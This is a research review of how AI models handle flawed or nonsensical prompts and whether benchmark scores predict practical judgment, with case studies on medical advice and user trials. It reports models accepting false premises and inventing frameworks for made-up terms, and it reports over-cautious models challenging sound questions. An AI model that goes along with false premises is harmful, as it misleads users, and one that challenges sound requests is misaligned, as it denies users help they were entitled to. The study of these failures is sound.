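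| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

Leading models reached 95% later in 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish them.

Models from different developers differed much more in how often they rejected mistaken questions than in how well they followed sound instructions. On HiL-Bench's database tasks with all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored within five points of each other. On BullshitBench, Claude models took the top 11 places, each scoring at least 74%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 rejected fewer than half of the prompts. A buyer who compared these models by their scores on tasks with complete information would not have seen this difference.

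Newer models generally did better, but progress was uneven. OpenAI's models rose from 12% (GPT-4o) to 48% (GPT-5.4). Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37%. Anthropic's rose from 43% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 79% (Sonnet 4.5). In May 2026 petergpt added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 prompts, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It therefore looks worse than GPT-5.4 on clear pushback, although it objected at least partly to 73 prompts.

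Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so a model that reasons longer puts more effort into building an answer. AbstentionBench similarly found that reasoning training made models abstain less.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested models on about 13,000 factual claims, each phrased in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% under the most forceful phrasing.

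Part of the improvement came from disagreeing more often. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. The studies' results may also differ because Sathyanathan and colleagues graded only whether a reply agreed with the claim, while BullshitBench's judges also consider how far the reply goes along with the question.

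### Detection or style of reply

Gostev's charts use the term "detection rate" for the share of replies that clearly push back. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, which analyses 8,000 published replies, objects to this term because a model can detect nonsense and still try to help. In reply to the prompt about fiduciary intensity, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the phrase "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it". It then built a scoring framework, and all three judges gave the reply 0.

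The critique also offers reply length as an explanation for the disappointing results with longer reasoning. Reasoning shortened Claude's replies by an average of 47 characters and lengthened other models' replies by 155. The judges are told to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which could put long replies at a disadvantage. But the correlation between changes in length and changes in score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes. Even that share may not be caused by length, since a model that takes a nonsensical question seriously has more to write.

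The objection to the label is fair, but mislabelled replies explain little of the gap between developers. Only 6% of the replies marked as accepting nonsense contained explicit signs that the model had noticed it. The critique's broader estimate of 25% also counts words such as "metaphor", which appeared more often in failures than in successes. If the judges had given that 6% a grade of 1, Anthropic's average would have risen from 1.35 to 1.36 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. Favouritism by the judges doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either, because the Claude judge was slightly harsher on Claude models than the other two judges were.

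Gostev does not appear to have answered the critique publicly, but the critique itself contains a good argument for the benchmark's design. If a model recognizes an invented medical concept and still recommends a treatment based on it, the user may be no safer than if the model had noticed nothing. The rule may be too strict in cases like the kitchenware shop. A model that told the manager the policy had lapsed, then added what the old terms would have given, would be helping her, but BullshitBench's judges might rate a similar reply as only a partial challenge.

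### Staying silent during a task

A model can also correct a mistake in one setting and ignore it in another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false premises, first alone and then within everyday writing tasks. When given only the question, DeepSeek V3.2 pointed out that Tesla's Model S did not launch in 2008, but it described the 2008 launch as fact when the same question came with a request for formal prose for a literature review.

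| Model | Corrected the premise alone | Also held firm in every task version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |

The right-hand column is a strict test because a model failed if it fully accepted the premise in any of up to ten versions. A model that fully accepted the premise 20% of the time would do so at least once in ten independent versions about 89% of the time. The tasks also included phrases that discouraged comment, such as "no disclaimers needed". Saying that the user was a student or had a deadline made almost no difference on its own. An instruction to stick to what the user had asked for raised full acceptance by about 10 points on average, and all the elements together raised it by about 33.

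Social pressure is therefore not the main explanation. The model provides the tidy paragraph the user asks for, but a user who writes "no disclaimers needed" probably doesn't know that the paragraph will contain an error.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error during the task. In Qwen3.5-9B, the false words produced almost the same internal activity and degree of surprise in both settings. This is weak evidence of recognition, since identical words should produce similar activity anyway. Stronger evidence came from adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with correcting mistakes. This restored 58% of the corrections that the task had suppressed, without supplying any new facts.

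### Tests that include sound questions

BullshitBench contains no sound questions, so its scores don't penalize over-caution. Other tests mix flawed and sound questions.

Without special prompting, most models are more likely to accept a faulty premise than to object to a sound one. *RPCBench* (2026) used 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one of each pair contained a faulty premise. Across 11 models, replies identified 49% of the faulty premises and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of conversations about images, found needless corrections on about 1% of sound turns. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices confidently answered 69% of questions with false premises and declined 0.7% of the answerable ones. Comparable small models did at least 42 percentage points better on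 the questions with false premises.

Telling a model to look for mistakes can make it overcautious. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, when instructed to check for false premises, challenged 74% of them but also 57% of sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections didn't help distinguish between them. Llama's results improved when a classifier used the model's internal activity to select which questions to check.

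How much these false alarms matter depends on how often users make mistakes. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions from real chats and found that about 13% contained a false presupposition. At that rate, about 130 of every 1,000 questions would contain one and 870 would not.

| Behaviour | Mistakes caught | Sound requests wrongly challenged |
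|---|---|---|
| Average model in RPCBench | 64 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check everything | 96 | 496 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking questions the classifier selects | 55 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to check everything | 99 | 679 |

The rows come from different tests, so they show only the rough size of the trade-off. Checking every question would lead Llama to make about five needless objections for every mistake it caught.

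Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with several methods designed to catch false premises. When they weighted the results by how common false premises are, simply answering the question scored best overall. The weak point was fact-checking. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 93% of false assumptions but accepted only 33% of true ones. With reasoning, it recognized 98% of the false ones and accepted 22% of the true ones. However, the sample of 100 chats is small, and challenging a harmless assumption usually does less harm than confirming a dangerous one about medicine.

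### What the rapid rise shows

Training on the test cannot explain the first big jump, which The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates to late 2025, before Gostev published the current 100 prompts. Training on the test more plausibly explains part of the later rise to 95%, because the prompts and marking instructions are public.

Chen and colleagues used different questions and a different marking scheme from BullshitBench, but Claude and Qwen 3.5 models did best on both tests and DeepSeek V3.2 did badly on both. This suggests that BullshitBench measures something broader than familiarity with its own prompts. When DeepSeek V3.2 saw the premises on their own, it corrected almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weakens the idea that general knowledge made the difference.

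General ability seems to help models notice mistaken questions. Larger models tended to score higher on BullshitBench, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and OpenAI's models improved as they became more capable. But DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Such large differences among capable models suggest that training also affects the scores, and Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense.

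It is less clear which part of the training matters. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic says it trains all its models to be honest, for instance by avoiding claims they can't support. This training could improve premise checking without any practice on nonsense questions. Imitating Claude doesn't seem to be enough, since models trained on large numbers of Claude's replies scored no higher, on average, than unrelated models.

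Training can also discourage a chatbot from pointing out that a question is mistaken. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports an example from RM-Bench, a test for the reward models that grade replies during training. The question was "Why can brown rice not speak correct English?" The answer key ranked a reply that invented a slang meaning for "brown rice" above one that called the question nonsensical. A developer who relied on such items would favour reward models that train a chatbot to answer nonsensical questions as if they made sense.

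## Correlations across models: whether higher scorers judge better

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% on BullshitBench, while other capable models scored above 70%. One case can't show how often models that do well on exams have poor judgment. To find out, researchers score many models on a benchmark and on a task outside it, then compare the two rankings. They usually express the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

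A buyer can use a correlation between benchmark scores and judgment across models to decide how far to trust a leaderboard. The correlation is less informative for developers because it can't show that raising a model's scores would improve its judgment.

### What a correlation of 0.64 means

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how safe models' medical advice is. Early versions reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between safety and scores on general benchmarks.

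A correlation of 0.64 means that the benchmark accounts for 41% (0.64 squared) of the variance, a measure of how widely results spread. The other 59% comes from other differences between the models and from chance. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve and two of the models are picked at random, the one with the higher benchmark score would give the safer advice about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

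But the figure is lower among the few leading models that most buyers choose from. Suppose the kitchenware shop tests dozens of models on a refund exam and on 100 messy email threads. Each extra 10 points on the exam goes with about five more threads handled well, but other differences between models typically add or subtract five. A model that scores 90% will almost certainly handle more threads well than one that scores 30%, because the expected gap is 30 threads. The expected gap between models that score 88% and 92% is only two threads, which the other differences can easily outweigh.

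Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. If *r* is the correlation among all models, and the leading models' benchmark scores are *u* times as spread out as everyone's, the correlation among the leading models is:

*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If benchmark scores vary only a third as much among the leading models as among all models, a correlation of 0.64 across all models falls to about 0.27 among the leading ones. The benchmark then accounts for 7% of the variance in how safe their advice is, and the higher scorer in a pair gives the safer advice 59% of the time.

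The formula assumes that an extra point on the benchmark brings the same average improvement in judgment at every level. So a weak correlation among leading models doesn't prove that the link between scores and judgment weakens at the top. To show that, researchers would have to find that extra points bring less improvement there than at lower scores.

### One general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor, which works like a weighted average of the ten scores, accounted for 75% of the variance. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have accounted for little more than 10%.

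Other studies found even more agreement between tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The equivalent factor in people usually accounts for 40% to 60%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% in a sample of frontier models, even though their narrower range of ability should have weakened the pattern.

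These results are a good reason to expect exam scores to predict judgment. If whatever makes a model good at programming also makes it good at graduate-level science, it may well help the model notice a missing purchase date. But all five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* consist of complete problems with checkable answers, so the shared factor could partly be skill at such problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong agreement among benchmarks as a weakness of current testing, because many benchmarks that measure the same thing leave other abilities unmeasured.

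Model size explains some of the correlation between scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compared 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Controlling for parameter count lowered the average to 0.48, so even among models of the same size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Before that adjustment, correlations between individual pairs of tasks ranged from 0.93, for two that involve recalling details from a list, to 0.11, for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying. The correlation between practical judgment and any of these tasks could fall anywhere in that range.

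A general factor also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark predicts anything outside the set of benchmarks analyzed. *One Capability or Many?* found that, for benchmarks of economic work, tests of how the benchmarks relate to one another gave different results from tests of what they predict.

### Fresh questions and different tasks

Rankings can also hold when the questions change, as they did when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in 2019. This is good evidence that those benchmarks were still useful for comparing models after years of reuse.

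Koyejo warns against treating the result as a general law, partly because close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, so there is no reliable ranking to preserve. A buyer who wants good judgment also needs the ranking to hold on a different task, which is much harder to achieve.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested that requirement with 23 openly available models from six families, which they scored on four well-known benchmarks of commonsense knowledge. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene is likely to continue. The other two cover social situations and physical objects. They also used a revised version of each benchmark, in which they or other teams had removed or reworded questions to fix known problems.

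The study then tested the models on eight outside tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. To check how well the benchmarks predict performance on these tasks, it fitted a statistical model to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth family's results, repeating this for each family. The table gives the share of the variance in accuracy explained by the best predictions using commonsense scores.

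| Outside task | What the model has to work out | Variance predicted in unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone mistakenly believes | 48% |
| TRIP | How objects change during a series of actions | 45% |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 24% |
| TimeDial | Times and durations in a conversation | Some, for accuracy only |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies without saying it | Some, but not for accuracy |
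| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | Some, but not for accuracy |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | None |
| SARC7 | Sarcasm | None |

("Not for accuracy" means that the prediction worked only for a second measure, which gives each type of answer equal weight.)

For False Beliefs, predictions based only on model size and three benchmarks that don't test common sense were worse than assuming every model would get the average score. With commonsense benchmark scores added, the predictions explained 48% of the variation in models' scores. On TRIP, adding them raised the share explained from about 4% to 45%.

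Overall rankings on commonsense benchmarks predicted rankings on outside tasks poorly. A model's position differed between the two by six places on average. Randomly shuffling 23 models would move each by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmark rankings were only a little better than a random order. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on an outside task had at best little more than one model in common.

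Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the commonsense scores added anything beyond general ability by adjusting the correlations for model size, model family and the three other benchmarks. No correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. One of the three other benchmarks, a set of questions on algebra, logic and college mathematics, was itself a notable predictor of performance on False Beliefs, so this result isn't evidence against general ability as a guide to the outside tasks.

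The missing correlations are compatible with the successful predictions for unseen families, because the predictions could use differences between families that the adjustment removed. The study could also easily have missed a real relationship, since it had only 23 models and made several adjustments. The correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP remained large, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

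Fixing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. Models ranked in much the same order on most revised versions as on the originals. The main exception was the reworded version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Benchmarks also predicted outside tasks from their own area no better than tasks from other areas.

This study is weaker evidence about today's models than its date suggests. Its models have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two of the newer families, date from 2024. Some of the outside tasks are also very short. CEI has 31 questions, so a model's score has a margin of error of up to about 18 points, and that much noise would weaken any correlation.

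The outside tasks were also multiple choice. The researchers calculated which listed answer each model assigned the highest probability, rather than reading replies, so a model could not ask a question or object to one. The Presupposition task comes closest to premise checking, but it tests whether a model recognizes what a sentence assumes, not whether the model checks if the assumption is true. The study is better evidence that model rankings transfer unevenly, even from one exam to another, than it is about practical judgment.

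### Advice on real medical consultations

Wu and colleagues used an outside task much closer to ordinary work. Their benchmark, NOHARM, is based on 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers chose 100 cases in ten specialties and altered details to protect patients' privacy. The cases keep some of the distracting details and missing context of the original messages, though the researchers added information where a case was too unclear.

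The researchers needed to score free-text advice that had no single right answer, so they first listed the actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight AI models proposed 17,278 actions, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9 by weighing its likely benefit against its likely harm. For a simple urinary infection, a standard antibiotic would rate highly and an opioid painkiller would not.

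A model makes an *error of omission* if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an *error of commission* if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Another AI model compares the advice with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The overall score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 does. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors eight times as much.

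One version of the paper focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system did better than no advice. The clinical tools did better than the general models.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. This is compatible with the overreaction that models showed on script concordance tests, because a model can give one finding too much weight and still leave out a necessary follow-up test. The marking tends to produce omissions, since the grader often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, and it may not have been clear that the answer should cover these. The general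 models did better when asked for complete recommendations. A doctor who treats the reply as a full plan might leave out a follow-up visit that the model didn't mention, though the omission does no harm if the doctor already plans to arrange one.

NOHARM also tests relevance triage directly. For each case, specialists approved ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but the clinical tools' performance dropped less than the general models'.

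Model rankings held up well on unseen cases, as they had with ImageNet. Scores on NOHARM's public and private cases correlated at 0.95. Models that the researchers deliberately trained on the public cases became almost perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. No other model showed that pattern, so leaked questions probably don't explain the results.

### How the correlation changed

Early versions of the paper presented correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 as a sign that benchmarks are only a moderate guide to safety. A June 2026 version, with 28 models in its main comparison, found a closer link overall but a much weaker one among the top half of the models. It measured the link by the share of variance that a typical general benchmark explains. The last two columns of the table convert the published figures into comparable terms.

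| Comparison | Variance accounted for | Strength of correlation | Higher scorer also does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early versions, safety | 37–41% | 0.61–0.64 | 71–72% |
| June 2026, overall score, all models | 62% | 0.79 | 79% |
| June 2026, overall score, top half | 20% | 0.45 | 65% |
| June 2026, severe errors, all models | 53% | 0.73 | 76% |
| June 2026, severe errors, top half | 9% | 0.30 | 60% |

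Wu and colleagues replaced many of the models and changed the scoring after the early versions, so the rise since then doesn't necessarily mean that models' judgment now follows their exam scores more closely. The early safety score, for example, weighted severe errors 25 times as heavily as mild ones and moderate errors five times as heavily, and the paper reported completeness and restraint separately.

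Restriction of range would produce much of the fall among the top half, because those models' benchmark scores vary less. If benchmark scores followed a bell curve, the top half would vary about 60% as much as the whole group, and the share of variance the benchmark explains should drop from 62% to about 37% for the overall score, and from 53% to about 29% for severe errors. The actual figures, 20% and 9%, are lower still. The difference could be due to a few very weak models that stretch the range of the full group, or to chance, since the top half contains only about 14 models. The link may also really be weaker among strong models, as the scoring argument implies, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

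Whatever the cause, a hospital that chose between two leading models by benchmark score would get the one with fewer severe errors about 60% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. It would learn far more by testing both models on cases like its own. But if it could use only one test to choose among models of widely varying quality, a leaderboard would serve it quite well.

Part of what the benchmarks don't measure seems to be style, such as how readily a model makes recommendations or guesses. In the early versions, OpenAI's models tended to avoid unnecessary recommendations but also to leave out useful ones. Models were safest at a moderate level of restraint, so a developer could make a model less safe by making it too restrained or not restrained enough, without changing what it knew. Models with the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience also differed widely in how often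 they guessed.

Even the strong correlation across all 28 models is hard to interpret as evidence about judgment. Good advice on a kidney problem requires both knowledge of kidneys and a sense of what matters, and general benchmarks test knowledge. NOHARM has no full-information control to separate knowledge from judgment. If models with more medical knowledge left out fewer necessary tests, the correlation would be high even if those models were no better at deciding what to do with an unclear request.

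### Medical exams and patient records

NOHARM compares advice with experts' opinions. Hospital records allow a different check, because they show what doctors diagnosed in real patients. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching questions from MedQA with the records of similar patients, then testing whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the patients.

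Unlike comparing rankings, this test would need only one model. An exam might rank ten models correctly and still mislead a hospital about which illnesses its chosen model handles well. Researchers could also use the records to check how common each exam topic is among a hospital's patients, since a model could earn much of its score on diseases the hospital rarely sees.

In small trials of this approach with real clinical data, Alaa and colleagues found "significant gaps" in the validity of popular medical benchmarks. Theirs is a position paper from March 2025, so it is more useful as an argument for checking benchmarks against records than as a guide to current models. It also shows how common the untested assumption is. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years, 60% relied on public benchmarks based on exams.

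Medical licensing exams are better supported as a predictor of performance for human doctors than for models. Examiners have refined them over decades, and researchers have compared doctors' scores with their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams work for models. A student who passes has usually also spent time with patients, whereas a model may have learned only from text.

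### From the model's advice to the physician's plan

Better advice from a model helps a patient only if the physician uses it. Wu and colleagues tested this in a randomized study of 101 US physicians, each of whom wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources; for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time under the study's instructions; and for two they could use anything, including AI. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill could not easily distort the comparison.

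Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI. Among those with access, the ones who used it scored considerably higher than the ones who never did, although this comparison is weaker because the physicians chose whether to use it. The number of messages they sent made no apparent difference, and they averaged fewer than two exchanges per case.

Physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them, but they also included useful actions it had not suggested. If they had added every recommendation from the chat to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

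## Randomized trials: what people achieve with the models

The physicians in the NOHARM trial left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations, and people without medical training may find good advice even harder to recognize. Randomized trials can measure the user outcome directly. Researchers randomly choose who gets the model, so the groups should be roughly similar in skill, age and other traits. A large difference in what the groups achieve is then probably due to the model. The results vary widely, and one of the most discouraging trials and one of the most encouraging both used GPT-4o.

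### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home and to decide what to do about it. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Others involve gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold.

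Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario. Four others had listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and naming any one of these counted as correct. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as a student's degree subject, so participants had to decide what to tell the model, a decision that the question's author makes in an exam.

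The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

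| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to a little under half of cases.

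The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. None of the three groups using models differed significantly from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The marking somewhat exaggerates the fall from 94.9%. An answer needed only one correct condition to count, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Some may have read about the right condition and not bothered to write it down. That doesn't explain why the controls did better, since they faced the same question and marking. However, the controls had good sources to consult, so the trial compares the models with a decent alternative rather than with no help.

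### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant gave more details later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

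The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". These are failures to judge which details matter. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

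Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important clue. But the symptoms they both described can also point to meningitis, so the model should have treated both messages as urgent or at least asked how the headache began.

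Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions named in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Participants who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the controls to recommend AI models to friends and family for medical questions.

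### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tested whether an exam would have predicted these results by giving the models 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their scores on a topic were almost unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

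The size of the gap is more informative than the lack of a relationship. Only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so one lucky guess could change a model's score on those topics by 10 points or more, and that much noise can hide a real correlation. The comparison was also between topics rather than between models, and three models are too few to show whether exams rank models in the right order for users.

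Simulated patients did not reproduce real people's results, even though the test included a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best course of action or none did.

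The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than someone who doesn't know which ones matter, even when it is instructed not to use medical knowledge.

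### Breaking down the gap

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the Oxford data to estimate where the correct answers were lost. They started from the models' performance on the full scenarios and made the test more realistic in steps.

| Situation | Relevant condition identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
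| Model reads the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – |
| Model replies once to a message written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
| Model and participant have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

They conclude that benchmarks could measure about half of the gap if they used messages from real patients and whole conversations. Measuring the other half requires observing what people decide. The exact split is uncertain. Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and using that figure instead of 64% would put 26 points in the part that benchmarks can test and 35 in the other.

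The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Each step removes a proportion of the remaining correct answers, so it removes more points if it comes early. In the table, participants keep 34 of the 64 remaining points in their final answers, or 53%. If the researchers had started with that step by showing participants the model's reply to the full scenario, and participants had again passed on 53% of the correct answers, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50%. People's decisions would then account for 45 of the 61 points lost, instead of 30. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the breakdown as a rough guide to what needs testing.

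Not all of this loss is due to poor judgment by the model. The first 12 points reflect information that participants left out of their messages. The best reply to an incomplete message is often a question, but a model gets no credit for asking one when the score depends on naming a condition. Some of these lost points may therefore be cases where a model was right not to name one.

The 19-point drop in conversation is better evidence of poor judgment, because a conversation lets the model ask for missing facts and so should raise accuracy. Models were sometimes distracted by details or added wrong suggestions to right ones. Participants also contributed to the drop, for instance by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to mention anything else.

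Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to the difference between a model's answer and a person's decision. But the model influences that decision. If two-thirds of its suggestions are wrong and it doesn't make clear which one is most likely or most dangerous, a reader without medical training has little basis for choosing among them. A model with better judgment might have avoided part of this loss by including less in its answers.

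### Newer models

The Oxford trial's models are now two years old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer ones would help users more or just widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered trial with participants in mainland China, could help settle this. Veeva's listing gives 6,360 participants without medical training. They diagnose a case unaided, then try again with help. According to Syfrah, another site that lists the trial, the help is either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. Because everyone answers twice, the researchers can measure how much each person improves.

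Two other studies from 2026 tested newer chatbots but didn't measure what users did. Catherman (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health fails to send patients to the emergency room* that OpenAI's health chatbot didn't recommend emergency care in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it. If that figure is representative, the chatbot's advice was often poor, regardless of how well users understood it.

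The other, by Tiller and colleagues, was an audit of chatbots' answers, though it appears in discussions of failed medical trials. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) explains that the researchers put questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% judged highly problematic. The chatbots declined only two of 250 questions. This is evidence that chatbots are poor at declining questions and checking their premises, but the researchers deliberately wrote questions that would strain the models, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers.

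### Health workers in Nigeria

Even physicians may not benefit from using a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients rather than written cases, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each, covering tests, diagnosis and treatment, then revised it after reading a model's comments. A physician separately examined each patient, provided the actual care and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

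Every patient got both an unassisted and an assisted plan, so this was not a trial of access to a model. The trial randomized only the order in which the physician read the two plans, and because of a software error, the randomization worked properly for only 491 patients. No health worker revised a plan without the model's comments, so a second look alone could have produced some improvement. This flaw biases the results in the model's favour, which makes their weakness more striking.

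The health workers said the model's advice had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the model's comments lowered that figure by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Missing medications became slightly less common, while tests of no clinical use rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

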